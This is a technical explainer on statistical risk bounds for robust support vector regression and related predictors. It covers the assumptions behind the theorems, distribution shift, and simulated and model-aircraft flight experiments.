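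The guarantee no longer holds if the user can choose the region freely after seeing the data. The factory's interval, for example, runs from the lightest to the heaviest of 500 parts. The theory allows regions that vary from case to case, so the user could look at the data and then declare that the 500 recorded weights cannot shift at all, while any other weight can shift by a kilogram. The count is 2 and the upper bound at β = 10⁻⁴ is 0.035, but practically every new part fails, so the risk is 1.

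Choosing only the attack size after seeing the data gives the bound much less opportunity to fail. In the earlier example, the rule predicts that no new value will exceed the largest of 100. Suppose a user sees the data and sets the attack size r to the distance between the largest value and the seventh-largest. An adversary can then reach six training values, so the count is 6. A new value fails if it exceeds the seventh-largest, so the risk behaves as if the count were always 7. At β = 0.01, the upper bound for a count of 6 is 0.18, and the risk exceeds this with a probability of only about 0.0004. This is well below β, so the bound still holds with the stated confidence here, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee the same for every band.

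A safe procedure is to fix a list of, say, 100 attack strengths before looking at any results and use β/100 for each. Stronger attacks include the weaker ones, so the upper bound at each listed strength also holds for every strength below it. The user can then pick any strength up to the largest listed and round it up to a listed value to find its bound. For a count of 24 out of 500 and an overall β of 10⁻⁴, using β/100 raises the upper bound from 0.108 to 0.122.

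## What "distribution-free" still assumes

The bounds hold for any data distribution. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) explains "distribution-free" in the usual way, as not having to assume that the uncertainty is Gaussian or even bounded. But that paper and the theorems on adversarial risk both still rely on cases drawn independently from a single distribution. The theorems also require a condition against ties, a convex training program solved exactly, and an adversarial region chosen in advance. They apply to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training set.

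### Independent cases

Near-duplicates are an easy way to lose independence. Suppose the factory weighs 50 parts ten times each, with tiny differences between readings, and records 500 weights. The interval from the lightest to the heaviest reading touches two of them, so s = 2. With N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the upper bound is 0.035. But the interval really depends on only 50 parts, and the probability that its risk exceeds 0.035 is

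0.965⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.035 × 0.965⁴⁹ ≈ 0.47.

The bound is false for almost half of all such training sets instead of one in 10,000. Even with 250 parts weighed twice each, the probability that it is false is about 14 times β. This problem can't be detected from the count. Keeping one reading per part and setting N to 50 fixes it, but raises the upper bound to 0.30.

Time series have the same problem, because readings taken a moment apart are nearly equal. Campi and colleagues had 36,006 data points from twelve flights of their model aircraft. They picked 1,350 at random and treated them as approximately independent.

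Random selection makes the cases close to independent draws from the pool of 36,006 points, so the bound applies to other points from those twelve flights. It doesn't cover a new flight, because taking more points from each flight still leaves a sample of only twelve flights. The general theory allows a case to be a whole recording, so a user could treat each flight as one case. But then N = 12, and even a count of zero gives an upper bound of 0.63 at β = 10⁻⁴. Campi and colleagues instead use the adversarial region to represent the differences between flights.

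### Rounded outputs

Rounding violates the assumption in Theorems 1 and 2 that the output has a density for any given input. Suppose the factory's scale rounds to the nearest gram and shows 50 grams for all 500 parts. Training then returns a zero-width interval at 50 grams. Every part lies on its border, so s = 500 and the lower bound on the risk is 0.966. Yet the risk is close to zero if the scale shows 50 grams for nearly every part the factory makes. Removing any one of the 500 parts leaves the interval unchanged, so none of them is a support element.

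In their 2023 paper on compression, Campi and Garatti prove an upper bound for SVR without the condition, assuming only independent sampling. They count the points outside the band, plus the smallest set of border points that, together with those outside, reproduces the band. In the rounding example one part is enough, so the count is 1 and the upper bound is about 0.03. Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. Counting all the border points also gives a valid bound, because the bound increases with the count, but here it would be a useless upper bound of 1.

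The argument also applies to attacks, because Campi and Garatti allow any yes-or-no definition of failure, provided the count includes every training case that fails. If a case fails when any part of its region lies outside the band, their result bounds the adversarial risk. The upper bounds in Theorems 1 and 2 therefore still hold after rounding, although Campi and colleagues assume the density condition in both theorems.

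The lower bound needs an assumption that rules out ties. Campi and Garatti show this with a rule that keeps up to 100 copies of a repeated value and discards the rest. If one value has probability 1, a sample of 500 gives a count of 100, and the formula returns a positive lower bound on the probability that a new observation changes what the rule keeps. The true probability is zero, because another copy never changes it. For SVR, they replace the assumption of a density with the slightly weaker condition that, for almost every input, no single output value has positive probability, which rounded outputs still violate.

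### Class labels

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts cases into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It minimises ‖w‖² + ρ Σ ξ_i subject to

1 − y_i(w·u_i − b) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

The condition against ties requires that, for any fixed w and b, the left side equals zero with probability zero. With w = 0 and b = −1, the left side is 1 − y, which is zero for every case labelled 1. Training can return this solution, for instance when all the training labels are 1.

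In their 2020 paper on relaxation, Campi and Garatti handle this by "heating" the problem, which means replacing the 1 in each constraint with 1 − αz_i, where α is a small positive number and z_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Exact ties now have probability zero, so the theorem applies for every α. They then "cool" the problem by letting α shrink to zero. If w is not zero in the original solution, the heated count and risk converge to the original ones.

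If w is zero, the classifier gives every case the same answer and the convergence can fail. Campi and Garatti analyse the two possible answers separately. These two analyses and the one for nonzero w can each fail with probability β, so the confidence drops to 1 − 3β. For a constant answer, the count is the size of the smaller class, which is 40 if there are 960 labels of one kind and 40 of the other.

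Cooling also requires that no hyperplane in the input space has positive probability. Suppose the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the label always equals the input. Ordinary training gives w = 1 and b = 0, and every case satisfies its constraint exactly, so the risk is zero. In the heated problem, a new case violates its constraint if its random number is smaller than that of every training case in the same class. This probability doesn't depend on α, so it doesn't shrink as the problem cools.

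Campi and Garatti's 2023 theory avoids these complications. It gives an upper bound on an SVM's probability of misclassification that holds with confidence 1 − β for any distribution. It cannot give a lower bound, because a correctly classified case can still violate its constraint and change the classifier if it lies too close to the boundary between the classes.

### Training and regions fixed in advance

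The count identifies the support elements only if training is convex. Suppose a program can choose only a slope of 0 or 1, and picks whichever gives the narrower band. A point well inside the flat band may be the only reason the steep band is wider. The point touches no border, so the rule doesn't count it, but removing it changes the chosen slope. Other non-convex programs, including those that train neural networks, can have the same problem.

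The solver must also reach the optimum. Suppose it stops slightly early on the factory's 500 parts and returns an interval slightly wider than the exact one. The lightest and heaviest parts no longer touch the border, so the count falls from 2 to 0 and the upper bound from 0.035 to 0.0245, although the risk has hardly changed. Counting every point within the solver's tolerance of the border fixes this. It doesn't help when a training run stops far from the optimum, because a point that was outside the band at an early step may have influenced the result even if it ends up well inside.

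If several solutions are equally good, the rule for choosing among them must not vary. For SVR the slopes are always unique, but γ and b may not be. Take the nine parts used earlier, whose heaviest weights are 50.6 and 50.7 grams, and set ρ to 0.5. Lowering the upper end from 50.7 toward 50.6 then reduces the width term of the objective by exactly as much as it increases the penalty term, so every upper end from 50.6 to 50.7 is optimal. A solver that returns 50.65 leaves one part above the interval and none on its upper border. The tie-breaking rule takes the smallest γ, which puts the upper end at 50.6, so the part on that border is counted too. According to Campi and Garatti, ties in support vector data description can occur only when ρ is 1/M for some whole number M, so a user can avoid them by choosing a ρ that is not of this form.

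Routine preprocessing can break these rules unnoticed. Many users rescale each input by its mean and standard deviation in the training set. Adding a case to the training set then changes the scale and the penalty on the slopes, so the band may move even if it already contained that case. Training then lacks the stability the proof requires. Users can avoid this by taking the scale from the sensor's specifications or from cases kept out of training.

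The proof also requires that the adversarial region not depend on the training set, though it may depend on the point, like the aircraft's ellipsoid. An attack of "0.2 standard deviations" or "a tenth of the band's width" violates this requirement if the user calculates the standard deviation or the width from the training set, because the same case would then have different regions in different training sets.

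### Corrupted training data

Campi and colleagues' result also applies to corrupted training data if a fixed rule moves each case by a distance of at most h. With balls of radius h, the upper bound computed from the corrupted cases also bounds the ordinary risk on genuine cases.

Rounding to the nearest gram is a rule of this kind. It moves each weight by at most half a gram, so h = 0.5. In the example where all 500 parts are recorded as 50 grams, the trained interval is a single point and every region extends beyond it. The upper bound is 1, which is right because hardly any part weighs exactly 50 grams.

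Training on copies half a gram lighter and half a gram heavier, with ρ above 1, gives a better interval of 49.5 to 50.5 grams, which contains every region. One part is again enough to reproduce it, so the upper bound on the risk for true weights is about 0.03 by the 2023 count.

Independent random errors of at most h, such as noise in a weighing scale, are also harmless, because the recorded cases remain independent. But the argument fails if an attacker sees all the cases before choosing which to alter, or inserts invented cases, which need not be near any genuine one.

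### When the distribution changes

All the bounds so far assume that new cases come from P, the distribution that produced the training set. This assumption often fails, for example when an engineer trains a predictor on simulator data and uses it in the real world, where cases follow a different distribution P′. Campi and colleagues show that the adversarial count can also bound the risk under P′ if the user knows how far P′ is from P.

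They measure this with the Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing cases from P with cases from P′, and take the average distance between the two members of a pair. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any pairing can achieve:

W(P, P′) = inf E[d(δ, δ′)].

Here δ follows P, δ′ follows P′, d is the distance between two cases, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing them. If every part becomes 0.1 grams heavier, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 grams. It is also 0.1 grams if 1% of the parts become 10 grams heavier and the rest stay the same.

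Theorem 5 assumes that W(P, P′) is at most a known number μ. Let the adversarial region of each case be a ball of radius R, and let s be the resulting count. Then

P^N{Risk′ ≤ ε_U(s) + μ/R} ≥ 1 − β,

where Risk′ is the ordinary risk under P′. Nobody attacks the predictor here. The balls serve only to measure how much a change in the data could hurt it. The theorem covers ordinary training as well as training on perturbed copies.

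The proof is short. Pair the old cases with the new ones so that their average distance is at most μ. (If no pairing achieves the infimum, one can get as close to it as desired.) By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ exceeds R with probability at most μ/R, so at most a share μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. Now suppose the predictor fails on a new case. Either the case is more than R from its old partner, or it lies in the partner's ball, which makes the partner an adversarial failure. Adding the two probabilities gives

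Risk′ ≤ Risk_A + μ/R,

and with confidence 1 − β, Risk_A is at most ε_U(s).

A larger R reduces μ/R but raises s, because more balls stick out of the band. To keep μ/R below 0.05, R must be more than 20 times μ, so the predictor has to withstand perturbations much larger than the average shift. This is because Markov's inequality covers the worst case. With μ = 0.1 grams and R = 2 grams, for example, about 5% of the parts might move by just over 2 grams while the rest stay put. If the user knows that no case moves by more than R, the term μ/R disappears. Otherwise, the user can divide β among several values of R and keep the best result.

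The new distribution may even depend on the trained predictor. The inequality between Risk′ and Risk_A holds for every predictor and every P′ within μ of P, whatever training set was drawn. Only the bound on Risk_A can fail by chance, and that bound doesn't depend on P′. An opponent could therefore study the finished band and choose the most harmful distribution within μ of P, and the risk would still not exceed the bound unless ε_U(s) was already false for that training set.

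### The convex hull of points in a disk

Campi and colleagues test Theorem 5 on points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1. The predictor is the convex hull of the points, and it fails on a new point that falls outside the hull. They compare the bound with the actual risk after two harmful shifts, each of which uses the whole budget μ.

The first shift moves all the probability in a ring at the edge of the disk to the disk's boundary, where it certainly lies outside the hull. With μ = 10⁻³, the ring is about 0.032 wide and contains 6.3% of the probability. Much of that was already outside the hull, so moving it wastes part of the budget. The second shift moves probability from just inside the hull to just outside it, which only an opponent who knows the hull can do.

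| | 500 points, μ = 10⁻³ | 2,000 points, μ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Radii tried | 30 | 50 |
| Best radius R | 23μ | 61μ |
| Term μ/R | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Upper bound on the risk | 0.2088 | 0.0662 |
| Risk after emptying the outer ring | 0.0719 | 0.0259 |
| Risk after moving points across the hull's edge | 0.1178 | 0.0374 |

In both experiments the bound is about 1.8 times the higher of the two risks. Neither shift is necessarily the worst possible, so the true gap may be smaller. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the bound has to hold for every distribution, not just a uniform disk. Each experiment uses only one sample of points, so it illustrates the size of the bound but gives little evidence of how often the bound would fail.

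The example has a small technical flaw. Campi and colleagues define f as the distance from a point to the hull, which is zero everywhere inside. This violates the condition against ties, which requires f to be zero with probability zero, and under the definition as written, every training point would count. Setting f inside the hull to minus the distance to the border fixes this. The new function is still convex in the hull and is zero only on the border. The count then consists of the points whose balls stick out of the hull, and these points always include the corners.

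### Where the value of μ comes from

The training set contains no information about P′, so the user cannot estimate μ from it. For example, a thousand runs of a simulator don't show how closely the simulator matches the real world. If the user's value of μ is too small, Theorem 5 guarantees nothing for any choice of β. The value of μ also depends on the distance d, which has to put inputs and outputs with different units on one scale.

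Estimating μ from a sample of the new distribution is hard in many dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) studies the worst average loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training sample. That distance has to be of order N^(−1/n) in n dimensions for the true distribution to lie within it. With 500 points, this is 0.045 in two dimensions and 0.54 in ten. Even in the disk, a user would need something like a million points to confirm a μ of 10⁻³ by comparing samples. With far fewer deployment cases, the user could test the predictor on them and bound the risk under P′ directly.

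In practice, μ has to come from knowledge of the process, such as how accurate a simulator is or how fast a sensor drifts. Theorem 5 is therefore most useful for "what if" questions, such as how large the shift can be before the bound exceeds 10%.

### Other treatments of a changing distribution

Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, had already combined the Wasserstein distance with balls around the training cases. The first half of the proof of Theorem 5 closely follows theirs. In their model the cases are independent, but the distribution may drift from one case to the next, as when a sensor slowly degrades. The user knows a limit on how far the distribution can move in any given number of steps, so older cases can get larger balls than recent ones.

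Campi and colleagues improve on this work with a bound that adapts to the count in the data at hand and applies to a predictor trained in the ordinary way. Yan and colleagues' main result requires the decision to satisfy the constraints throughout the balls, whose radii match the assumed shift.

Yan and colleagues' bounds don't require convexity or an exact optimum, because they cover every decision that satisfies the constraints. This generality can make the bounds loose when there are many variables. In their stationary example with ten variables, the bound on the probability of failure includes a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For a band with 500 kernel coefficients, the factor would be 2⁵⁰⁰. Theorem 5 has no such factor, but it assumes that all the training cases come from one distribution, so it doesn't cover drift within the training set.

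Another way to describe a shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if this distance is at most 0.02, a conformal guarantee weakens by at most 0.02. The same holds, without using balls, for any bound on risk, because failure is an event.

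The two distances suit different shifts. If 2% of cases are replaced by cases 100 units away, the total variation distance is 0.02, while the Wasserstein distance may be as large as 2. But suppose the output always equals the input, and a faulty sensor then adds 0.001 to every output. None of the new cases could have occurred before the fault, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001. Theorem 5 is useful for the sensor fault but practically useless for the rare large changes.

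Sometimes the decision itself causes the shift. If the factory publishes the range of weights it will accept, suppliers may adjust their parts to fit. Theorem 5 covers this reaction as long as the resulting shift stays within μ. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) sets no such limit and instead samples from the distribution that a decision produces. It draws cases under a decision x and uses them to find a new decision y. The guarantee for y applies to the conditions that x created, so it may no longer hold if the factory publishes y and the suppliers adjust again.

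## Tests on simulated and flight data

Campi and colleagues apply their bounds to two data sets, both at β = 10⁻⁴. The first consists of simulated points around a curve and shows how a user might choose between bands. The second comes from flights of a scale-model aircraft and includes held-out data to compare with the bounds.

### Five bands around a noisy curve

The simulated training set has 500 points, each with one input and one output. The outputs follow the sinc function, sin(x)/x, plus random noise whose size depends on the input. The sinc function has a tall central peak and smaller ripples on both sides. Training uses τ = 0.001 and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(u − u′)²/4), which treats nearby inputs as similar.

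The adversary may move each point anywhere within a disk of radius |cos(3u/2 + π/3)|/20, which varies with the input between zero and 0.05.

Campi and colleagues train five bands on these points. They train two plain bands on only the clean points, one with ρ = 4 and one with ρ = 0.05. They train two robust bands with the same values of ρ on the five copies of each point described earlier, one at the centre of its disk and four on the edge. The fifth band also uses ρ = 4, but its attacks are exaggerated. The four outer copies are 1.5 times as far from the centre, beyond the adversary's reach.

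| Training | γ | Count without attack | Bounds on the ordinary risk | Count under attack | Bounds on the adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ρ = 4 | 0.3765 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 | 24 | 0.016 to 0.11 |
| Plain, ρ = 0.05 | 0.1998 | 21 | 0.013 to 0.099 | 67 | 0.072 to 0.22 |
| Robust, ρ = 4 | 0.4256 | 3 | at most 0.039 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.2472 | 25 | at most 0.11 | 32 | 0.025 to 0.13 |
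| Exaggerated, ρ = 4 | 0.4596 | 4 | at most 0.044 | 4 | at most 0.044 |

At ρ = 4, robust training cuts the count under attack from 24 to 7 and halves the upper bound on the adversarial risk, while γ grows by 13%. At ρ = 0.05, the count falls from 67 to 32 and the upper bound from 0.22 to 0.13, while γ grows by 24%. In both cases the absolute increase in γ is just under 0.05, the radius of the largest disk.

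Lowering ρ has the opposite effect. Between the two robust bands, γ falls by 42% and the upper bound becomes 2.4 times as large. (The paper's text gives the reduction in width as about 58%, but the narrower band is 58% as wide as the other.) Compared with the robust band at ρ = 4, training on exaggerated attacks raises γ by a further 8% and lowers the upper bound from 0.055 to 0.044.

The counts also show how five copies can fail to represent a disk. The robust band at ρ = 4 contains every copy of every training point, and only three points have a copy on its border. Yet seven disks extend outside the band, four of them between their copies, at places not included in training. Exaggerating the attack closed these gaps. All 500 disks fit inside the fifth band, and its count of 4 comes entirely from points with a copy on the border.

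### What the intervals can and cannot separate

The intervals do not prove that robust training lowered the adversarial risk. At ρ = 4, the plain band's interval runs from 0.016 to 0.11 and the robust band's from 0 to 0.055, so both risks could be 0.03. At ρ = 0.05, both could be 0.10. The robust band certainly has a better guarantee, because its upper bound at ρ = 4 is half the plain band's, and that may be all a user needs.

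The interval for the plain band at ρ = 0.05 lies entirely above those for two other bands. The plain band's adversarial risk is at least 0.072, compared with at most 0.055 for the robust band at ρ = 4 and at most 0.044 for the band trained on exaggerated attacks. By the union bound, all ten intervals in the table hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. But the two safer bands are more than twice as wide, so their lower risk is unsurprising.

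It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from robust training and how much from extra width. An alternative is to train the plain band at ρ = 4 and then widen it by a fixed margin chosen in advance. A later theorem by Carè and colleagues covers this change. For the upper bound, it is enough to count the seven points that shaped the original band, plus any others whose disks stick out of the widened band. If the margin is large enough for every disk to fit, the count is seven, the same as for the robust band. Campi and colleagues do not try this simpler method, so their example does not show whether training on copies does better than adding a margin.

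The ordinary risks, on clean data, are even harder to compare because Theorem 2's upper bound can be loose for a robust band. At ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.099 for the plain band and 0.11 for the robust one, but the robust band's ordinary risk may well be lower.

### Raising the strength of the attack

Campi and colleagues also plot the bounds on the adversarial risk against attack strength, for the plain and robust bands at ρ = 0.05. They vary the strength by multiplying every disk's radius by a factor λ, so λ = 0 means no attack and λ = 1 gives the original disks.

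The table gives two points on each curve. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the plain band's count rises from 21 to 67 and the robust band's from 25 to 32. The plain band's upper bound is slightly lower at λ = 0 (0.099 against 0.11) and much higher at λ = 1 (0.22 against 0.13), so the curves must cross in between. The robust band's curve is flatter because training has left room around most of the points.

Suppose the user can accept an adversarial risk of 0.15. The equation for the bounds then allows a count of up to 39. The robust band stays within that limit at the full attack strength of λ = 1, but the plain band exceeds it under some weaker attack.

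When λ is below 1, the theory provides no lower bound for the robust band. The plot's caption mistakenly names the plain band instead. The plain band is trained only on the centre of each disk, which belongs to a disk of any size, so Theorem 1 gives both bounds at every λ. The robust band is trained on points at the edge of the original disk, which lie outside any smaller disk, so only the upper bound of Theorem 2 remains. This matches the table, where only the plain band has a lower bound at λ = 0.

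### Sixteen flights of a model aircraft

The second experiment concerns loss of control in flight, the largest category of fatal accidents among commercial jets. NASA studied it with the Generic Transport Model, a remotely piloted, twin-turbine aircraft built at 5.5% scale. According to *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024), the aircraft weighs 26.2 kg, has a wingspan of 2.09 metres, and was designed so that pilots could fly it into drastic upsets and recover it safely.

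In each of 16 flights, the aircraft increased its angle of attack until it stalled, then performed a recovery manoeuvre. NASA wants to predict lift from the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, and to state the uncertainty, in order to improve autopilots and make flight simulators more realistic.

The training set is the same random sample of 1,350 points from the first 12 flights. The first test set contains 5,000 of the remaining points from those flights, and the second contains 5,000 of the 12,002 points from the other four flights. The adversarial region is again the ellipsoid that represents the differences between flights.

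Both bands use fourth-order polynomials of the two angles and a ρ large enough that no training point falls outside the band. The plain band is trained on the recorded points, while the robust band is trained on 15 copies of each point, spread over the surface of that point's ellipsoid.

| | Plain band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Count without attack | 16 | 14 |
| Bounds on the ordinary risk | 0.0027 to 0.0317 | at most 0.0293 |
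| Failure rate on the same 12 flights | 0.0136 | 0.0020 |
| Count under attack | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on the adversarial risk | 0.048 to 0.120 | 0.0020 to 0.0293 |
| Failure rate on the four new flights | 0.0192 | 0.0034 |
| Estimate of the adversarial risk | 0.076 | 0.0136 |

The robust band is 18% wider than the plain band, and its upper bound on the adversarial risk is about a quarter of the plain band's. On real data from four new flights, the plain band fails on 96 of the 5,000 points and the robust band on 17. As in the simulated example, a plain band with a margin added might have done equally well.

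### The ordinary bounds pass a fair test

The first test set is ideal for measuring the ordinary risk because it comes from the same pool of points as the training set but wasn't used in training. The plain band fails on 68 of the 5,000 test points, or 1.36%, with a sampling error of about 0.16 percentage points. The true rate for these 12 flights is therefore well inside the interval from 0.27% to 3.17%. It is also close to the share of training points counted, which is 16 out of 1,350, or 1.19%.

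The robust band fails on 0.20% of the same points. The 2.93% upper bound on its failure rate holds but is loose here, at about fifteen times the observed rate.

Bounding the plain band's ordinary risk may not have required the count. If the features include every product of the two angles up to the fourth order, there are 14 slopes. Adding b and γ gives 16 variables, which equals the count. The older Beta bound needs only the number of variables and would bound the ordinary risk at about 0.026, slightly better than 0.0317. But it would not have shown that 108 of the 1,350 ellipsoids stick out of the band.

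### The adversarial bounds do not

The evidence for the adversarial bounds is much weaker. Campi and colleagues wanted to take one matching point from each of the four new flights, treat the four as draws from a single adversarial region, and record a failure if any fell outside the band. They found matching the points impractical, so they instead multiplied the failure rate on the new flights by four, which gives 0.076 for the plain band and 0.0136 for the robust one. Both estimates lie within the bounds.

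They acknowledge two errors in this estimate. Multiplying by four counts a group more than once if several of its points fail together, which makes the estimate too high. Four points also cannot represent the infinitely many in an ellipsoid, which makes it too low. They hoped these errors would roughly cancel.

There is no particular reason why both estimates should fall inside their intervals, and the test was hard to fail, because multiplying by any number from 2.5 to 6.2 would also have put them there. Without the multiplication, the plain band's failure rate of 0.0192 would have been below the lower bound of 0.048. That would not have contradicted the theory, because a new flight supplies one altered version of a case, while the adversarial risk concerns the worst version.

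Without any multiplier, the theory predicts that the failure rate on the new flights cannot exceed the adversarial risk if each new point lies in the ellipsoid of a corresponding case from the old flights. The observed rates of 0.0192 and 0.0034 are below the upper bounds on that risk, 0.120 and 0.0293. But they are also below the upper bounds on the ordinary risk, so the extra protection was not needed on these four flights.

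Campi and colleagues could have run a much better test by drawing the ellipsoid around each of the 5,000 points in the first test set and counting the ellipsoids that did not fit, as they did for the training points. With polynomial bands, they were able to do this check exactly. If the plain band's adversarial risk is about 0.08, the test would have estimated it to within about 0.004. Nothing in the definition of adversarial risk prevents the same check on real data, though they describe it as natural for simulated data and suggest that real data do not allow it.

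Such a test would show whether the interval is right for the chosen ellipsoid, but only new flights can show whether that ellipsoid describes real differences between flights. Campi and colleagues take its dimensions from "specific studies" and do not say which flights those studies used. If the studies used the 12 training flights, the ellipsoid depends on the training data, and the theorem no longer strictly applies.

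### A simulation that would test the coverage

Even a perfect comparison on one training set would reveal little about how often the intervals are wrong. Campi and colleagues could have tested this in their simulated example, where they can draw as much data as they like. But they use the example only to illustrate the method, and never compare its bounds with the true adversarial risk. Their convex-hull example tests only the bound for a changed distribution.

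Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either experiment. The follow-up by Carè and colleagues generalises the method but does not repeat the tests. It lets a user train for one requirement and certify another afterwards, such as training a controller to keep a system stable and then checking whether it does so with a safety margin. The proof pairs the decision with the number of training cases that fail the second requirement, much as the 2025 proof pairs the band with a list. The examples come from control design and involve no adversary.

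Campi and Garatti ran a test of this kind for the ordinary risk in their 2020 paper on relaxation. They drew 200 training sets of 2,000 points each around a sinc curve, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3. They trained a band on each set and estimated its risk from 10,000 further points. All 200 estimates fell within their intervals at β = 10⁻⁴. The estimates also filled much of the range between the bounds, which suggests that the bounds were not very loose.

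This result rules out only gross errors. If the theorem holds, 200 attempts produce at most 0.02 false intervals on average, so finding none was almost certain. But a method whose intervals were false 1% of the time, a hundred times the claimed rate, would still have had a 13% chance of producing none.

A large β makes failures frequent enough to count. Paccagnan and Tirlea used 0.05 when they simulated the rule that attains the one-sided bound. A test of the adversarial interval could run as follows:

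1. Choose a known distribution, such as Campi and Garatti's sinc curve with Laplace noise of scale 0.1. (They print a scale of 1, but then a band with their γ of about 0.30 would miss roughly three quarters of the points, instead of about 5%.)
2. Fix the disks, the training copies and ρ, and set β to 0.1.
3. Draw 500 points, train a plain band and a robust band, and calculate the count and the interval for each.
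4. Draw 100,000 new points and find the share whose disks stick out of each band. For a risk of 0.05, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.0007.
5. Repeat the previous two steps 10,000 times and record how often the risk lies outside the interval.

The theorem allows an average of at most 1,000 false intervals per band. More than about 1,100 would be strong evidence of an error in the proof or the program. The test should also include other noise distributions, because the theorem covers all of them and a single one might be easy.

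Far fewer than 1,000 failures would not be surprising. In the earlier example, where the rule predicts that no new value will exceed the largest of 100, the risk and the distribution of the count are known exactly. For evenly spread values, an attack of size 0.05 and β = 0.1, the interval fails to contain the risk less than 1% of the time. A simulation would show whether the intervals for SVR are similarly cautious, and so how much narrower they could be for typical data.

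## Other bounds computed from training data

Counting points that touch or leave the band is one way to measure how closely training has fitted the data. Other theories use the flexibility of the whole class of predictors, how far training has moved from a starting guess, or the number of training cases needed to rebuild the predictor. Some of these theories apply to neural networks, which the theorems for convex programs do not cover.

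### Bounds for a whole class of predictors

A uniform bound accounts for overfitting by covering every predictor that training could have chosen. If every predictor in a class has risk at most 0.1 above its empirical risk, then so does the trained one, however training picked it. But the bound must allow for the worst predictor in the class, even if training never produces a predictor like it.

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a class is. Label each of the N training inputs +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the predictor in the class whose outputs match these labels best. The average quality of the best match is the complexity:

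(1/N) E[sup Σ σ_i f(u_i)],

where σ_i is the random label of input u_i and the supremum is over all predictors f in the class. A class that can match coin tosses can also match the accidents of a training set.

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, extend this to attacks on the input. They consider classifiers that answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of f(u), and move the attack from the data into the classifier. Let Ψf be the output of f after the worst attack of size r. For a linear classifier f(u) = w·u + b,

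Ψf(u, y) = w·u + b − y r‖w‖_*,

where y is the true label and ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the slopes. The adversarial loss of f is exactly the ordinary loss of Ψf, so standard bounds for ordinary risk apply to the transformed classifiers.

Take a loss between 0 and 1 that equals 1 whenever the classifier is wrong and changes no faster than its output. Suppose that every classifier in the class has ‖w‖ ≤ M and ‖w‖_* ≤ M_*, and that no training input is longer than R. Then, with confidence 1 − β, every classifier in the class satisfies

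Risk_A ≤ (average transformed loss on the training set) + 2MR/√N + rM_*/√N + 3√(ln(2/β)/2N).

A user can calculate every term. Let N = 500, β = 10⁻⁴, MR = 5 and rM_* = 0.5, and suppose the transformed loss is zero on all the training cases. The three remaining terms are 0.447, 0.022 and 0.299, so the bound is 0.77. The attack contributes very little, and the last term is the same whatever the class. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would require about 118,000 training cases.

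Ψf has no simple formula for neural networks, so Khim and Loh replace it with a version in which the adversary can choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output. This is at least as harmful as a single perturbation for the whole network. The resulting bound contains the product of the norms of the layers' weights. With two hidden layers, three weight matrices whose norms are all 10, and inputs no longer than 1, the main term is about 5,330/√N. Bringing that term down to 1 takes 28 million cases, and a bound of 1 or more is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

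In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) survey certificates for networks and likewise class norm-based bounds as computable but vacuous. They add that these bounds sometimes rise when a network's true performance improves.

### How much data is enough

Much of the theory instead concerns how many cases to collect before training. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024), for example, uses Rademacher complexity to derive the sample size needed for a desired accuracy and confidence under an attack of a given strength. This sample size is of the same order as without an attack.

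Some bounds of this type also use the VC dimension d of a class of predictors, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. When d is finite and the sample is large enough, choosing the predictor with the fewest training errors works well without an adversary, but with one it can fail even when d = 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes with d = 1, no method that returns a single member of the class can learn to resist attacks. Their alternative combined many members, but the number of training cases it needed grew exponentially with d.

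One way to shrink the problem is to limit the adversary. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) assumes that each input has at most k altered versions, and in that setting the required sample grew with log k. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes the dependence on k, and covers adversaries with infinitely many options. The method is simple:

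1. Draw many random resamples of the training set, with repetition.
2. On each resample, choose the predictor with the fewest adversarial errors.
3. Let all these predictors vote, and return the majority's answer.

An adversary may be able to fool a single predictor from step 2 on a large share of new cases, because it needs only one perturbation of each case that works. Montasser proves that a fixed perturbation of a new case fools only a small fraction of the predictors on average. To fool the vote, an adversary has to fool at least half of them with the same perturbation, which is possible for few cases.

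If some predictor in the class has an adversarial risk of zero, the vote's adversarial risk is at most of order

d/N + ln(1/β)/N

with confidence 1 − β. The number of voters needed is of the order of the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and predictors. It equals d for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. This cost is unavoidable in general. For some classes, any method that solves the training problem fewer times than the dual dimension has, with probability at least 1/3, an adversarial risk above 1/5, no matter how many cases it sees.

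None of this certifies a particular predictor. The phrase "of order" leaves a constant factor unspecified. With d = 10, N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the expression above is 0.038, but a constant of 20 would make it 0.77. A user also cannot check that the class contains a predictor with no adversarial risk. Without that assumption, the theorem bounds only how much the learned predictor's risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class, which is unknown. Even with a constant of 1, the bound on that excess would be about 0.89 in this example.

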